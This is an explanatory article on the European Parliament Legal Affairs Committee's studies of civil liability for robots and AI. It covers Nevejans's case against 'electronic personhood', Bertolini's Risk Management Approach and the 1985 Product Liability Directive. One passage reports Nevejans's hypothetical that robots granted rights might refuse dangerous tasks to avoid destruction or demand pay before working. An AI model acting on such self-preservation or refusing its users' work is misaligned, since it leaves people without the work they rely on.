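# Studies on robot and AI liability written for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee

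## The committee, its studies and the liability rules they discuss

The European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) handles questions of civil law. Since 2016 it has asked outside legal scholars who should pay when a robot or an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone or damages property. Nevejans (2016), in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, rejected the idea that a robot could become a legal person and owe compensation itself. Bertolini (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, proposed that for each kind of technology, the single party best placed to control and manage the risk should pay, whether or not it was at fault. Bertolini (2025), in a second study with the same title, applied this reasoning to high-risk AI systems, the categories that the law subjects to stricter rules. Compensation would come from a single operator, defined as whoever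 controls the system and benefits economically from its use.

### How a study comes about

Nathalie Nevejans worked at the Université d'Artois in France and Andrea Bertolini at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa when they wrote for the committee. Neither was a member of the Parliament or its staff. The European Parliament's *Policy departments and other sources of expertise available to committees* describes how committees get such studies. A committee's coordinators, the members who lead for each political group, decide to request a study. A policy department, a unit of the Parliament's administration, then commissions an outside expert and oversees the work. The authors or the department generally present the result at a committee meeting.

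The department that serves JURI was called the Policy Department for Citizens' Rights and Constitutional Affairs in 2016 and 2020, and by 2025 the Policy Department for Justice, Civil Liberties and Institutional Affairs. All three studies carry much the same disclaimer, that the opinions are the author's own and do not necessarily represent the official position of the Parliament. Each may be described as "a European Parliament study", but the members never voted on any of the three.

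JURI can also turn to the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), a separate part of the administration. According to EPRS's *Expertise for better law-making*, committees may ask it to check whether the Commission has properly assessed the effects of a proposed law, to evaluate how existing laws work, or to estimate the added value of a law that the Parliament wants and the cost of inaction. EPRS produced two such assessments on AI liability. The first, an "added value assessment", accompanied JURI's draft report of 2020, according to the extract in civile.it's *Dossier sulle responsabilità da Intelligenza artificiale*. The second appeared on 19 September 2024 and supplemented the Commission's own impact assessment of its proposed AI Liability Directive. EPRS assessments differ from the policy department's studies mostly in their task, which is to weigh a particular legislative plan,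 whereas Nevejans and Bertolini could say what the law ought to be.

The service also houses STOA, a technology assessment unit whose work is easy to confuse with the JURI studies. The opening citations of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) include a STOA study on the ethics of cyber-physical systems but not Nevejans's study, although JURI had requested it for the same file.

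### From a draft report to a request for a law

The committee sets out its own position in a report, which is separate from the studies. For each file, it names one of its members as rapporteur. Under the European Parliament's *Rule 56* (2025), the rapporteur prepares the report and presents it to the full Parliament. A first draft contains a motion for a resolution and, where the aim is a new law, an annex recommending what that law should contain. It also contains an explanatory statement, which is the rapporteur's sole responsibility and is not put to a vote.

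A draft report represents only the rapporteur's position. Other members then table amendments, sometimes many of them. Parltrack's *Activities of Evelyne GEBHARDT related to 2020/2014(INL)* lists 121 under one member's name for the AI liability file of 2020. The text becomes the committee's report once the committee has voted, and a resolution of the Parliament once the plenary has voted. Delvaux (2016) floated the best-known idea in this debate, the status of "electronic person" for sophisticated robots, in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. That text was a rapporteur's draft that grew out of a JURI working group, and the Parliament had not adopted it at that point.

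A resolution of this kind is still only a request. Under Article 17(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the Union can adopt legislative acts only on a proposal from the European Commission, its executive, unless the treaties provide otherwise. Brussels Report's *The EU Commission's Legislative Monopoly Must End* quotes this rule and argues against it. The Parliament amends and votes on what the Commission sends. Since the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, it has also had the right to request a proposal, now set out in Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. According to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Article 225* (2016), the Parliament may request "any appropriate proposal" by a majority of its component members, and the Commission must give its reasons if it declines.

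A majority of component members means more than half of all the seats, so an absent member in effect counts as a vote against. *The European Parliament as legislator*, a scholarly account of these requests, gives two reasons why they are rare, this threshold and a fear that overuse would make them less effective. Getting permission to start is easier. A committee needs the authorisation of the Conference of Presidents (the Parliament's President and the leaders of the political groups), but under the European Parliament's *Rule 55* (2025) the Conference can only refuse a report that requests legislation if the treaty conditions are not met.

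The Commission decides whether to act on the Parliament's requests for legislation. In February 2017 the Parliament asked for a directive on civil law rules for robots, according to the official summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*. The Commission proposed its AI Liability Directive more than five years later, in September 2022, and withdrew it in 2025. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that the Commission was defending the withdrawal in October 2026, after lawmakers had called for the directive's revival. The Parliament approved a new agreement with the Commission on 11 March 2026, according to Wahl's *New Parliament-Commission Framework Agreement*. The agreement promises better follow-up to Article 225 requests, but the Commission keeps the final say.

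JURI has made two such requests on liability. The second had Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, as rapporteur. Voss's draft, the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), gave 16 of its 27 pages to recommendations for a regulation on the operation of AI systems. The studies and the nearest committee reports line up as follows:

- **October 2016, Nevejans.** Mady Delvaux's draft report dates from 31 May 2016. The committee's version, Delvaux (2017), in *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, followed on 27 January 2017 and the resolution on 16 February 2017.
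- **July 2020, Bertolini.** Voss's draft dates from the spring of 2020 and the committee's report from 5 October. The Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 October 2020, together with two others on AI, as the commentary *AI and Civil Liability* notes.
- **24 July 2025, Bertolini.** This study examined the Commission's 2022 proposal, not a rapporteur's draft. Its notion of the operator comes from the 2020 resolution, which makes Voss's report the closest in substance.

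The studies of 2016 and 2020 both appeared between the rapporteur's draft and the committee's vote, while members could still change the text.

### One accident, five kinds of claim

The studies assume that the reader knows the basic forms of civil liability. One example accident can show how they differ. A delivery robot swerves on a pavement, knocks over a pedestrian and breaks her wrist. A courier company bought the robot from a manufacturer and operates it, and one of the company's employees monitors a dozen such robots from a control room.

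Under fault-based liability, the pedestrian sues whoever behaved carelessly. She must prove that this person fell below the standard of conduct the law expects, that she suffered damage, and that the carelessness caused it. She has a good case if the company sent the robot out with worn brakes, but probably none if the robot swerved for a reason that nobody foresaw and nobody can reconstruct. Every member state has such a rule, though Bertolini notes that the rules vary somewhat.

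Vicarious liability makes one person legally responsible for what another does. Suppose a company's robot injures a pedestrian because an employee in the control room ignored a warning light. The pedestrian can sue the company, which has more money than the employee, but in most legal systems she must still show that the employee was at fault and was doing the company's work at the time. Bertolini groups this with other indirect forms of liability, such as those for children, animals and things in a person's custody, and thinks courts could apply them to the owners and users of advanced machines. In countries with a broad rule on things in custody, the pedestrian only has to show that the robot was in the company's charge and that it hurt her. Some countries then let the company avoid liability by proving that it took proper care.

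She cannot rely on contractual liability, because it requires a legal relationship that existed before the accident, and she had no dealings with anyone involved. If the robot crushed the contents of the parcel, the customer who was waiting for it can sue the seller or the delivery service, and must prove the contract, the failure to perform it and the loss. Lawyers usually consider this an easier claim than negligence.

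Strict liability does not depend on fault. A statute names who must pay, such as the robot's operator, and the pedestrian has to prove only that she was injured and that the robot caused the injury. The company cannot defend itself by showing that it maintained the robot perfectly, although a statute may excuse it for events beyond anyone's control. Many countries already treat car owners this way. The aim is to place the cost of accidents on whoever profits from running the risk, rather than to assign blame. The company can insure against that cost and spread it through its prices.

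Finally, under product liability, the pedestrian can claim against the manufacturer. She must prove damage, a defect in the robot, and a causal link between the two, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Several of these claims can arise from the same broken wrist, against different defendants and under different rules of proof. Bertolini warns that a victim who cannot tell which party's contribution mattered may give up, or may sue the weakest defendant because that one is easiest to find. The costs then never reach the firms that control the risk. In his view, a court can in theory always find a responsible human being, so the problem is the cost of doing so rather than a gap in the law. His remedy, the Risk Management Approach, would have the law choose in advance one defendant for the victim to sue.

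### The 1985 Product Liability Directive

Of these five routes, only product liability had a general EU statute when JURI began its work. The Product Liability Directive of 1985 makes producers liable for damage caused by defective products, even without proof of fault. Its drafters had manufactured goods in mind, and each of its main concepts fits those goods better than it fits a machine that learns.

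The directive defines a product as any movable item, and includes electricity. The delivery robot clearly qualifies. The text does not mention software, and lawyers disputed for decades whether a program supplied on its own, which a customer downloads or uses online, counts as a product. Under the directive, the pedestrian could sue the maker of the finished robot even if the fault lay in its navigation program. She could also sue the separate firm that supplied that program over the internet, but only if a national court considered the program a product.

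A product is defective when it lacks the safety that people may reasonably expect, given its presentation, its foreseeable use and the time when the producer put it into circulation. The test covers safety, not performance, so arriving late does not make a delivery robot defective. A product also does not become defective because a better model comes out later. People roughly agree on how safe ordinary goods should be, but they may not agree about a delivery robot on the pavement. A judge could compare it with a careful human courier, the best robot on the market or its own published accident rate, and an injured pedestrian might win on one comparison and lose on another.

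Opacity causes claimants the most difficulty when they have to prove causation. The directive requires the injured person to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Engineers can often trace a snapped axle to a bad weld, but a system that has learned from data has no single line of code that makes it swerve. Its behaviour results from a very large number of numerical settings. The robot's log may show that it turned left at 14:02 but not why. The cause could be a dirty camera, an outdated map, a lost connection, a misclassified shadow or the employee's late command. Lawyers speak of "alternative causation" when any of several causes could explain the harm and the claimant cannot show which one did. Expert evidence may narrow the list, but its cost is seldom justified for an injury such as a broken wrist.

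The directive also gives the producer defences, two of which depend on when the product went into circulation. Under the development-risk defence, the producer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at that time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may exclude this defence, but most have kept it. Bertolini argues that it brings fault back into a regime meant to work without it. The argument has force, because asking what a producer could have known is close to the question a court asks in a negligence case. The other defence applies where the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation. If a robot keeps learning or receives new software every month, the manufacturer can say that it was safe when sold and became dangerous later. The pedestrian can reply that the capacity to learn dangerous behaviour was itself a defect from the start,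 and the 1985 text does not settle which of them is right.

Sources disagree about how well the directive worked in practice. A 2018 Commission report found it "fit for purpose" and future-proof. Bertolini examined the cases that had reached courts across the member states and found them concentrated in three groups: cases about simple products such as raw materials, cases about very large harms such as those from medicines, and cases brought by businesses. Bertolini concludes that the directive works only where the sum at stake justifies the cost of a lawsuit, and that it fails for the small claims that automation will make more common. The pattern is some evidence for this, but court records omit settlements, so they cannot show on their own how many victims went uncompensated. The 2025 study adds that there is no evidence that product liability made producers invest more in safety. Safety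 regulation and fear of a bad reputation seem to have done so instead.

The directive also limits claimants to compensation for death, personal injury, and damage to private property above a threshold. It excludes damage to the defective product itself. This exclusion does not affect the pedestrian, but it matters to the owner of an expensive autonomous machine that wrecks itself. Bertolini expects such losses to be among the largest.

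In 2024 the Parliament and the Council replaced the 1985 directive with one that expressly covers software and eases some of the claimant's burden of proof, but keeps the development-risk defence. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so a pedestrian injured in 2030 by a robot marketed in 2025 will still have to claim under the 1985 rules.

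## Nevejans's case against making robots legal persons

Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the Socialists and Democrats group, doubted that ordinary liability rules were adequate for robots that learn. In her draft report of 31 May 2016 for the European Parliament, she accepted that those rules work when a victim can trace the robot's act to a maker, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided it. But she argued that a robot that learns from its own experience may do something nobody could have foreseen, and that the rules then do not identify who has to pay. She concluded that the law needed rules on how a machine could itself be responsible, and perhaps a new legal category alongside persons, animals and objects.

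Paragraph 31 of the draft listed six options for the Commission to explore before it proposed a law. Five concerned insurance, compensation funds and a register of robots. The sixth, 31(f), would make at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations", including an obligation to make good any damage they caused. The pedestrian with the broken wrist could then presumably sue the delivery robot itself and be paid from a fund in its name. Delvaux did not rank this option above the others. She left it out of the detailed recommendations annexed to her draft, where she asked for strict liability, compulsory insurance and a fund.

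### The argument of the study

Nevejans, who finished her study that October, began with why the law makes anything a person. Sometimes the reason is a likeness to human beings. People who want legal personality for animals, for example, argue that some animals are conscious and can suffer. Nevejans acknowledged that Delvaux had made no such claim for robots. The new status had a practical purpose, which was to make somebody or something liable.

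The other reason for granting legal personality is to give a non-human entity, such as a company, a legal existence. Nevejans argued that companies are a poor precedent for robots, because a company can act only through the human beings who represent it and is "a mere empty shell" without them. She asked whether a human being would also represent the electronic person.

If a human acted in the robot's name, the robot's legal personality would be a fiction, and Nevejans thought it absurd to build such an elaborate mechanism for so little. Without a human, the robot would have to be a legal actor in its own right. She believed that Delvaux leaned towards this option, since the draft applied the status to robots that make decisions or deal with third parties independently. But a machine has no consciousness, feelings or will of its own. Nevejans thought it impossible for a machine to take part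 in legal life without a human, and she did not expect this to change within the 10 to 15 years that the draft covered.

Nevejans also argued that an insurance scheme, perhaps with a compensation fund, would compensate victims far more effectively than legal personhood. Delvaux's list already included both. Nevejans did not elaborate, but her point is easy to support. A new robot owns nothing, so a pedestrian who wins a judgment against it can collect only from a fund or insurance policy that people or companies have paid for. That money would compensate the pedestrian just as well if the robot were not a legal person.

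Nevejans also objected to the rights that would come with the status. She asked whether a robot would have a right not to be destroyed, or rights to dignity, equality with humans, retirement and pay. She argued that a robot sent into a hostile environment might refuse to cross a zone where it risked destruction. A farm robot might demand leave, and a care robot might want a salary before it looked after an elderly person. She wrote that nobody would buy such machines, so the status could destroy the market it was meant to help. Delvaux had given some grounds for the worry about pay, since paragraph 31(b) mentioned payments to robots "for their services". But those payments could go into the compensation fund, and Delvaux had not suggested that a robot could refuse to work without them.

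Nevejans's last objection, which goes beyond liability, is that calling a lifeless object a person would blur the line between human and machine, revive the Western fear of artificial beings and eventually reduce people to the rank of machines. She blamed science fiction for the idea of robot personhood. She offered no evidence that a term in a liability statute could have such effects, and the law has long called companies persons without obvious harm to the standing of human beings. But some robots, unlike companies, have a face or a voice, so the comparison does not fully answer her concern.

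### Bertolini's comparison with companies

In the second chapter of his 2020 study, Bertolini examined the same question and found that people on both sides had confused two ideas. On one reading, calling a machine an "electronic person" means that it is a being that deserves rights or can bear blame. Bertolini rejected this as firmly as Nevejans had, because all existing machines are products and some human has always designed, used or altered them. He also argued that the law punishes people partly to change how they behave, but a machine does not fear punishment, and if a court ordered its destruction, only the owner would suffer. He thought that if anyone could build a machine free enough to count as a legal subject, the law should ban it.

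On the other reading, personality is simply a legal device. Nobody thinks that a company has feelings or human dignity. The law treats it as a person because this saves its members, employees and creditors a great many separate contracts, and because it keeps the company's money apart from its owners' money. Bertolini saw no reason of principle to deny the same device to a class of AI systems if it proved useful. He identified four conditions under which it might:

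- Several parties have to coordinate. Where many firms build, train and run one system, such as a program that gives professional advice, a victim may be unable to separate their contributions. She could sue the electronic person, which would pay her and then recover the cost from its members, for instance by cutting the profits of the firm that supplied the faulty part.
- Someone needs to separate assets and limit liability. The electronic person would start with its own capital, keep some of what it earned to meet claims, and protect its investors from losing more than they put in.
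- The public needs to know who has an interest in the system. Companies must register and disclose information, and similar duties could apply to programs that trade shares in fractions of a second.
- The state wants to tax the activity differently, perhaps to encourage products it considers desirable. Bertolini mentioned this but did not pursue it.

Critics had already questioned the limit on liability. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, warned in 2017 that legal personality for robots would weaken the preventive effect of liability law and create a moral hazard. A firm has less reason to make its robot safe if the robot is liable in its place. Bertolini complained that the committee had not explained its reasoning. He pointed out that the law already caps liability for aircraft and nuclear installations, and that legislators can require insurance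 or a bond where a cap might leave victims without full compensation.

Bertolini also considered the argument that the firms could simply form an ordinary company together, and called it valid. He replied that they might prefer to stay separate and keep their profits apart, whereas the law could force an electronic person on them. This is a weak reason for creating electronic persons, because the law can also make one of the firms liable and leave it to recover from the rest, as Bertolini himself favoured. He accepted that other legal tools are preferable "for most of, if not all, existing applications".

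The two scholars therefore disagreed mainly about how much Nevejans had proved, and little about what the Parliament should do with the robots of 2016 or 2020. Her claim that a machine without a will cannot be a legal actor is still sound, and so is her preference for insurance and funds, at least for present uses. Her claim that legal personhood is pointless if a human acts for the robot is too strong, because the same reasoning would make companies pointless. It does hold in a narrower form, since the businesses that make and run robots are mostly companies already, and putting another legal person between them and the victim would usually add nothing.

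Nevejans's premise that legal persons act only through humans is normally true of companies, but the law may not always require it. Bertolini cited the American legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argued in 2015 that some US state laws may allow a limited liability company to continue without any members. Its founder could withdraw and leave an algorithm to carry out the company's articles. Such an entity would still have no will in Nevejans's sense, but it could own property and pay damages.

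The argument from rights does not work against Bertolini's version, because legislators can grant rights one at a time. A company, for example, can own property but has no right to retire. The argument was a fairer criticism of Delvaux's draft, which promised "specific rights" without naming them. Bertolini called the fear of blurring the line between humans and machines legitimate, but thought legislators could calm it by stating clearly that machines are products.

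### Who should pay instead

Nevejans agreed with Delvaux that liability law needed some changes to deal with autonomous robots. She supported the draft's proposal to make strict liability the rule. But she wanted the phrase "robots' liability" banned because it implied that the robot might owe something, and proposed "vicarious liability for the robot(s)" instead. She wrote that only a physical person should be liable, with insurance to cover the cost. Taken literally, this would exclude companies, but she listed producers among those who should pay, so she probably meant anyone except the robot.

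The victim would turn first to the Product Liability Directive, which Nevejans thought could cover missing warnings and poor safety systems as well as broken parts. If its conditions were not met, liability would depend on the cause of the damage. The designer or producer would be liable for a design or production error, such as a faulty algorithm. The user or owner would be liable for damage the robot caused in use or while still learning. But if the victim was an employee who worked with the robot, the rules on accidents at work would apply. Many robots come with open-source software, which lets buyers write their own applications. If one of these applications caused harm, its programmer would in principle be liable.

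Liability was harder to assign for hired robots. A demonstration robot may learn something at each of several shops, and after an accident nobody may know which shop's teaching caused it. Nevejans proposed that the firm hiring out the robot should remain liable unless evidence pointed to someone else. This is her only rule that determines who pays when the cause remains unknown. Under the others, the victim still has to find out what caused the accident before she knows whom to sue. Nevejans admitted that it would be "tricky" to decide where responsibility truly lies.

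Delvaux had suggested a sliding scale that would reduce the other parties' responsibility as the robot's autonomy grew. Nevejans worried that judges with little knowledge of the technology would struggle to apply it. More seriously, if the robot is not a person, nobody would be liable for the share that the humans no longer bear.

Nevejans also warned against a special regime for autonomous robots. Each side would argue for whichever regime suited it, and the court would need an expert to measure the machine's abilities before it could choose the applicable law. A delivery robot, for example, steers itself, but an employee in a control room can intervene, so lawyers could argue at length over whether it is autonomous. She suggested that the same rules might apply to all robots.

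One recital of the draft (recitals are the lettered statements of reasons at the start of a resolution) applied Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics to designers, producers and operators until robots became self-aware. In Asimov's stories, a robot may not harm a human being, must obey orders and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Nevejans objected that Asimov had made the laws vague on purpose, to produce interesting plots, and had addressed them to robots, not people. The mention of self-awareness alarmed her more, and she wanted strict regulation of any research that might make a machine conscious, because humans would then have to respect its rights and might not survive competition with it.

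In place of Asimov's laws, she proposed nine ethical principles addressed to the people who make and use robots, based largely on human dignity and other fundamental rights. They include a right to refuse care from a robot, protection from emotional manipulation and equal access to the technology. She noted that the ethical charter annexed to Delvaux's draft would have no legal force of its own.

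### From the draft to the resolution

The committee finished its report on 27 January 2017, about three months after Nevejans finished her study. By then, members had rewritten much of the liability chapter. The idea of electronic persons became paragraph 59(f), with the wording that the Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017. Delvaux's final report differs from the draft on several points that Nevejans had raised:

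| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Committee report, January 2017 | Nevejans's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic persons | "specific rights and obligations" | "in the long run"; must make good damage; no mention of rights | Drop the idea |
| Scope of the status | Robots that decide or deal with others independently | The same, but only "possibly" | Drop the idea |
| Payments to robots | Could go into the robot's fund | No mention | No pay for machines |
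| Effect of autonomy | Less responsibility for the other parties | More responsibility for the trainer; for now a human must answer | Simplify; only humans answer |
| "Robots' liability" | Used | Mostly "civil liability for damage caused by robots" | Ban the phrase |
| Strict liability | The rule | One of two approaches for the Commission to assess | Keep as the rule |
| Asimov's Laws | Apply to makers and operators until robots become self-aware | Apply to makers and operators; no mention of self-awareness | Do not treat as law |
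| "Smart robot" | Used | Used | Avoid the term |

Members moved towards Nevejans's position on legal personality without accepting her conclusion. They removed the rights from the proposed status, postponed it, and added that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human. They also rewrote a recital so that it no longer called it urgent to decide whether robots should have a legal status, but they kept the status on the list of options. They moved away from her position on strict liability and kept the reference to Asimov's laws.

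It is harder to show that the study caused any of this. It came early enough to have had an influence, and the committee had asked for the advice. The closest match is the removal of "robots' liability", a small drafting point that Nevejans had made explicitly. The new phrase resembles the title of her section on the subject, though it is also the plainest alternative. However, the resolution cites another study and not hers, and the explanatory statement in the committee's report thanks experts "from very diverse backgrounds" without naming them.

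Other influences are easier to trace. Several committees sent JURI opinions on the draft, and members copied parts of these opinions almost word for word. The statement that robots should complement human abilities and not replace them came from the industry committee, and a recital about the shrinking middle class came from the employment committee. The revised Asimov recital added a reference to "built-in autonomy" and self-learning. Both expressions also appear in the opinion of the civil liberties committee, which wanted robots to obey humans and never harm them. None of Nevejans's sentences reappears in this way. Her study may have encouraged the changes on personality, but proof would have to come from the members who proposed them or from their stated reasons.

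### The open letter of 2018

Nevejans evidently did not think she had won. In *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (2018), an appeal for signatures, she told colleagues that the Commission was drafting its first strategy on AI and robotics and might include legal personality for robots. She said she had written an open letter "to fight against this drift". In RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a legal scholar who took part in a seminar on the letter at Utrecht University also names her as its author and dates it to March 2018.

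The number of signatories varies from source to source because people kept signing. Nevejans had more than 100 when she made her appeal. In *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*, Delcker (2018) counted 156 experts from 14 countries in April. By 8 June the total was 257, according to RENFORCE Blog.

The letter called the status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", as Euronews (2018) reported. It repeated the study's main argument more systematically, going through the existing models on which a robot's personality might rest. If legislators copied the personality of human beings, the robot would acquire human rights, which the signatories considered contrary to European human rights law. A robot modelled on a company would need human beings behind it to direct it. The letter added a model that the study had not discussed, the trust of English and American law, in which one person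 manages property for the benefit of another. A trust also ultimately requires a human being. Bertolini's reply about companies applies here too, since an electronic person of the kind he describes would have human stakeholders.

Delvaux answered on 13 April 2018. Agence Europe's *Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* reports her saying that the Parliament had never intended to do so and had only asked the Commission to analyse the question. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) reports that she wanted to start a discussion about liability and did not present e-personhood as the best solution. The resolution supports her account. Paragraph 59 only asks the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions", although Nevejans's appeal described the resolution as proposing legal personality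 for robots. Delvaux had sounded more ambitious a year earlier, when she presented her report in Nextgov's *The EU Is Exploring Legal Personhood for Robots* (2017) as an outline of what the Commission should establish, including what robots are in law.

Some signatories had more modest reasons than those given in the letter. A RENFORCE Blog contributor signed because they thought paragraph 59(f) should have been "more cautiously drafted" after more thorough study. At the Utrecht seminar, the legal scholar Sybe de Vries asked whether the EU had the power to make robots legal persons. The EU can harmonise national laws where the internal market requires it, but a wholly new civil law regime for robots would be hard to justify on that basis.

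The Commission never proposed the status. Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, first responded in 2017 by calling the European Parliament's report crucial and pointing to an existing public-private partnership on robotics. In 2019 an expert group on liability appointed by the Commission gave a fuller answer. Bertolini quotes its conclusion that there was "currently no need" for legal personality, because the risks of even fully autonomous technologies are generally attributable to people or existing companies. The group added that an electronic person would need its own funds to pay claims, which would in effect cap liability, and that victims would then try to get past the cap by suing the people behind the robot. Bertolini largely agreed about existing technology but objected that the group had generalised to every possible application. The Parliament rejected legal personality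 for AI systems in its resolution of October 2020.

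## Bertolini's 2020 case for making one party strictly liable

Under most of Nevejans's rules, a victim had to find out what caused the accident before she knew whom to sue. In the study he finished for JURI in July 2020, Bertolini tried to spare victims this step by having the law name the defendant in advance. He first considered what such a law should cover and concluded that it could not cover "AI" as a whole.

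### Why "AI" makes a poor legal category

Bertolini compared definitions of AI from dictionaries, computer science and policy papers and found no agreement. A driverless car, a smart toothbrush and a program for medical diagnosis may all count as AI, but they have little in common technically and can do very different kinds of harm. The same technique can also be harmless or worrying depending on its use, as with facial recognition that unlocks a phone or monitors a crowd. People tend to stop calling a technique AI once it becomes ordinary, so the scope of a statute on AI would change over time.

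Some policy papers define AI as a system that chooses the best action to reach a goal. Bertolini pointed out that this definition covers a chess program, which needs no regulation, and may leave out a program that chooses badly, which is more likely to hurt someone.

He also noted that legislators have separate liability rules for medical malpractice, road accidents and nuclear plants, and he saw no reason to merge them just because hospitals and cars will both use AI. A general EU rule would also move whole fields from national law to EU law.

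The variety of AI does not by itself prevent a general liability rule. Negligence law applies to both toothbrushes and cars because it leaves courts to decide whether the defendant was careful enough. Variety becomes a serious obstacle when the law must name the defendant in advance, since no single description identifies the right party for a car, a drone and a diagnostic program.

### The claims that nobody brings

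Bertolini argues that a human can always be held responsible for a machine, even one that learns, whether that is the person who designed it, chose to use it, altered it or trained it. For example, a designer who lets a machine keep learning unsupervised after sale can fairly be held responsible for the result if a more controllable method was available. But proving which of these people is responsible may cost more than the claim is worth.

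Bertolini's examples are deliberately trivial. A faulty sensor leaves the air conditioning at full power while a family is on holiday, which damages the system and runs up the electricity bill. Another makes a self-driving car bump the car in front. The 1985 Product Liability Directive excludes damage to the defective product itself and property damage below €500, and few owners would pay an expert to prove a defect just to recover the rest. The family's own insurance might cover the loss, but then the manufacturer would not pay for it. Bertolini worried that firms whose products cause a lot of small damage would gain an advantage over more careful competitors.

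In its 2018 evaluation of the directive, the Commission took the small number of court cases as a sign that most people settle. Bertolini objected that the researchers had interviewed a narrow group of producers, legal experts and IT representatives. He also quoted their finding that in about 20% of cases courts awarded compensation on a legal basis other than the directive, usually contract law. He thought this might mean that victims struggle to win under the directive. However, the finding is weak evidence that victims go uncompensated, because these claimants did receive compensation.

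Bertolini accepted that even under strict liability, which removes the need to prove fault, victims will not bring small claims if causation is too hard to prove. His proposal therefore depends as much on having a single, obvious defendant as on strict liability.

### How the Risk Management Approach works

Bertolini's method has three steps:

1. Legislators choose a class of applications that are alike in their technology, their use and the problems they raise. Drones and driverless cars both move through public space, but they belong to different classes because their likely accidents and the businesses behind them differ.
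2. They examine the EU and national law that already applies to the class. If victims receive compensation and the costs reach those who profit, they leave the law alone.
3. Otherwise, they draft a rule that makes one party answer to the victim. They choose the party best placed to identify the risk, control it and manage it, usually through insurance.

The chosen party is strictly or even absolutely liable, with hardly any defences. The victim brings her whole claim against it, which Bertolini calls a "one-stop shop". After paying, it can recover the money from whoever caused the accident, or share the loss under earlier contracts.

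The party that pays first need not bear the final cost. It can buy insurance, which replaces an uncertain loss with a known premium, and include the premium in its prices. But insurers may refuse to cover a new product if they have no accident data or the market is too small, and a duty to insure could then prevent the product from being sold. For such cases, Bertolini suggested a compensation fund financed by producers, service providers, users or the state, typically with a cap on damages.

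Bertolini's model was the EU's consumer sales law. Someone who buys a faulty washing machine can demand a repair, a replacement or a refund from the shop, which can then claim against the manufacturer. This shows that directing all claims to one party can work, but the approach is harder to apply to accidents. The shop risks little more than the price of the machine, and the buyer knows which shop sold it. A person hit by a drone may not know who was flying it, and her injuries may cost far more than the drone did. The party that compensates her also bears the risk that the firm at fault has gone bankrupt.

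Bertolini's test can also point to more than one party. The manufacturer of a driverless car controls its software, but the owner is used to buying insurance. Bertolini thought either could be the liable party and that the choice would affect which technology prevailed. Legislators would have to make that choice on other grounds.

### Compensation before blame

Bertolini wanted liability law to concentrate on compensating victims, although lawyers usually expect it to discourage carelessness as well. He relied on an argument from the economics of law that strict liability makes producers invest no more in safety than fault-based liability does, because they must pay for accidents however much they have spent on preventing them. He thought safety regulation and reputation do more to encourage safety, and cited Helland and Tabarrok's 2012 study of general aviation. He concluded that anyone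 who is not solely to blame for her own injury should receive at least some compensation. Marchisio likewise considered it inappropriate to treat liability for AI devices mainly as an incentive to invest in safety (*In support of “no-fault” civil liability rules for artificial intelligence*, 2021).

The economic argument does not fully support Bertolini's case. Even if strict and fault-based liability lead to the same spending on safety, both may lead to more spending than no liability would. His own test also assumes that liability has some deterrent effect. If liability hardly affects behaviour, it should not matter whether the liable party can control the risk, only whether that party can insure against it.

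### Four kinds of machine

In his last chapter, Bertolini applied the method to four classes and recommended different solutions:

| Class | Current law | Who should pay the victim | New EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | Adequate | Employer or social insurance, as now | Not needed |
| Connected and automated vehicles | Inadequate | Owner or manufacturer | Needed |
| AI tools for medical diagnosis | Inadequate | Hospital, producer or service provider | Reform needed |
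| Drones | Partly adequate | Operator | Useful but not urgent |

Bertolini considered industrial robots that work beside people, robots that move around a factory, and exoskeletons that workers wear. An injured worker can claim from social insurance or the employer without proving that the robot was defective, even if she or a colleague was careless. The employer can then claim against the manufacturer or the firm that installed the robot. These businesses have contracts and technical knowledge, so Bertolini saw no need for reform. His conclusion relies heavily on national law, since EU rules on workplace safety do not require employers to insure. He named Austria, Spain and France as countries that require employers to do so.

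Cars have no such arrangement. As people do less of the driving, product liability overlaps more with national traffic law. Compulsory insurance does not help much if nobody knows who must insure against which risk. Bertolini imagined a partly automated car that runs over a pedestrian on a zebra crossing. The pedestrian might have a claim against the owner, the driver, the manufacturer, the internet provider, the operator of the smart road or a mobility company. If she sues only one, the court may blame another, and suing them all may cost more than she can afford.

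A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis made with the help of software can sue the doctor or hospital for malpractice and perhaps the software's producer under product liability law. Bertolini feared that doctors would practise defensively, choosing tests and treatments to protect themselves from lawsuits. Under his proposal, the patient would claim against the hospital or the producer, and the doctor would no longer be directly liable for using the software.

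### A prosthetic hand and a car crash

One of the study's medical examples shows how much a victim may have to prove. An amputee has a robotic hand that reads his nerve signals, turns them into movements and keeps a log. He crashes while driving and is hurt, perhaps along with other people. Either he drove carelessly or the hand misread a signal and jerked the wheel.

To win against the producer under existing law, he has to find a nerve signal in the log that the hand misread. He must then show that the crash would not have happened if the hand had read the signal correctly, and that the misreading came from a defect the hand already had when he received it. Analysing the log could cost more than he would recover for a minor crash.

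Bertolini did not propose a solution for this example, but his method suggests one. The producer seems the natural defendant, because it designed the link between nerve and machine and can compare the records of many users. If the producer were strictly liable, the driver would not have to prove a defect, but he would still have to show that the hand caused the crash and not his driving. Legislators could remove this burden too by making the producer pay for any crash to which the hand might have contributed, but the producer would then in effect be insuring its customers' driving. The people in the other car would do better to claim from the driver's motor insurer, since EU law already makes that insurance compulsory.

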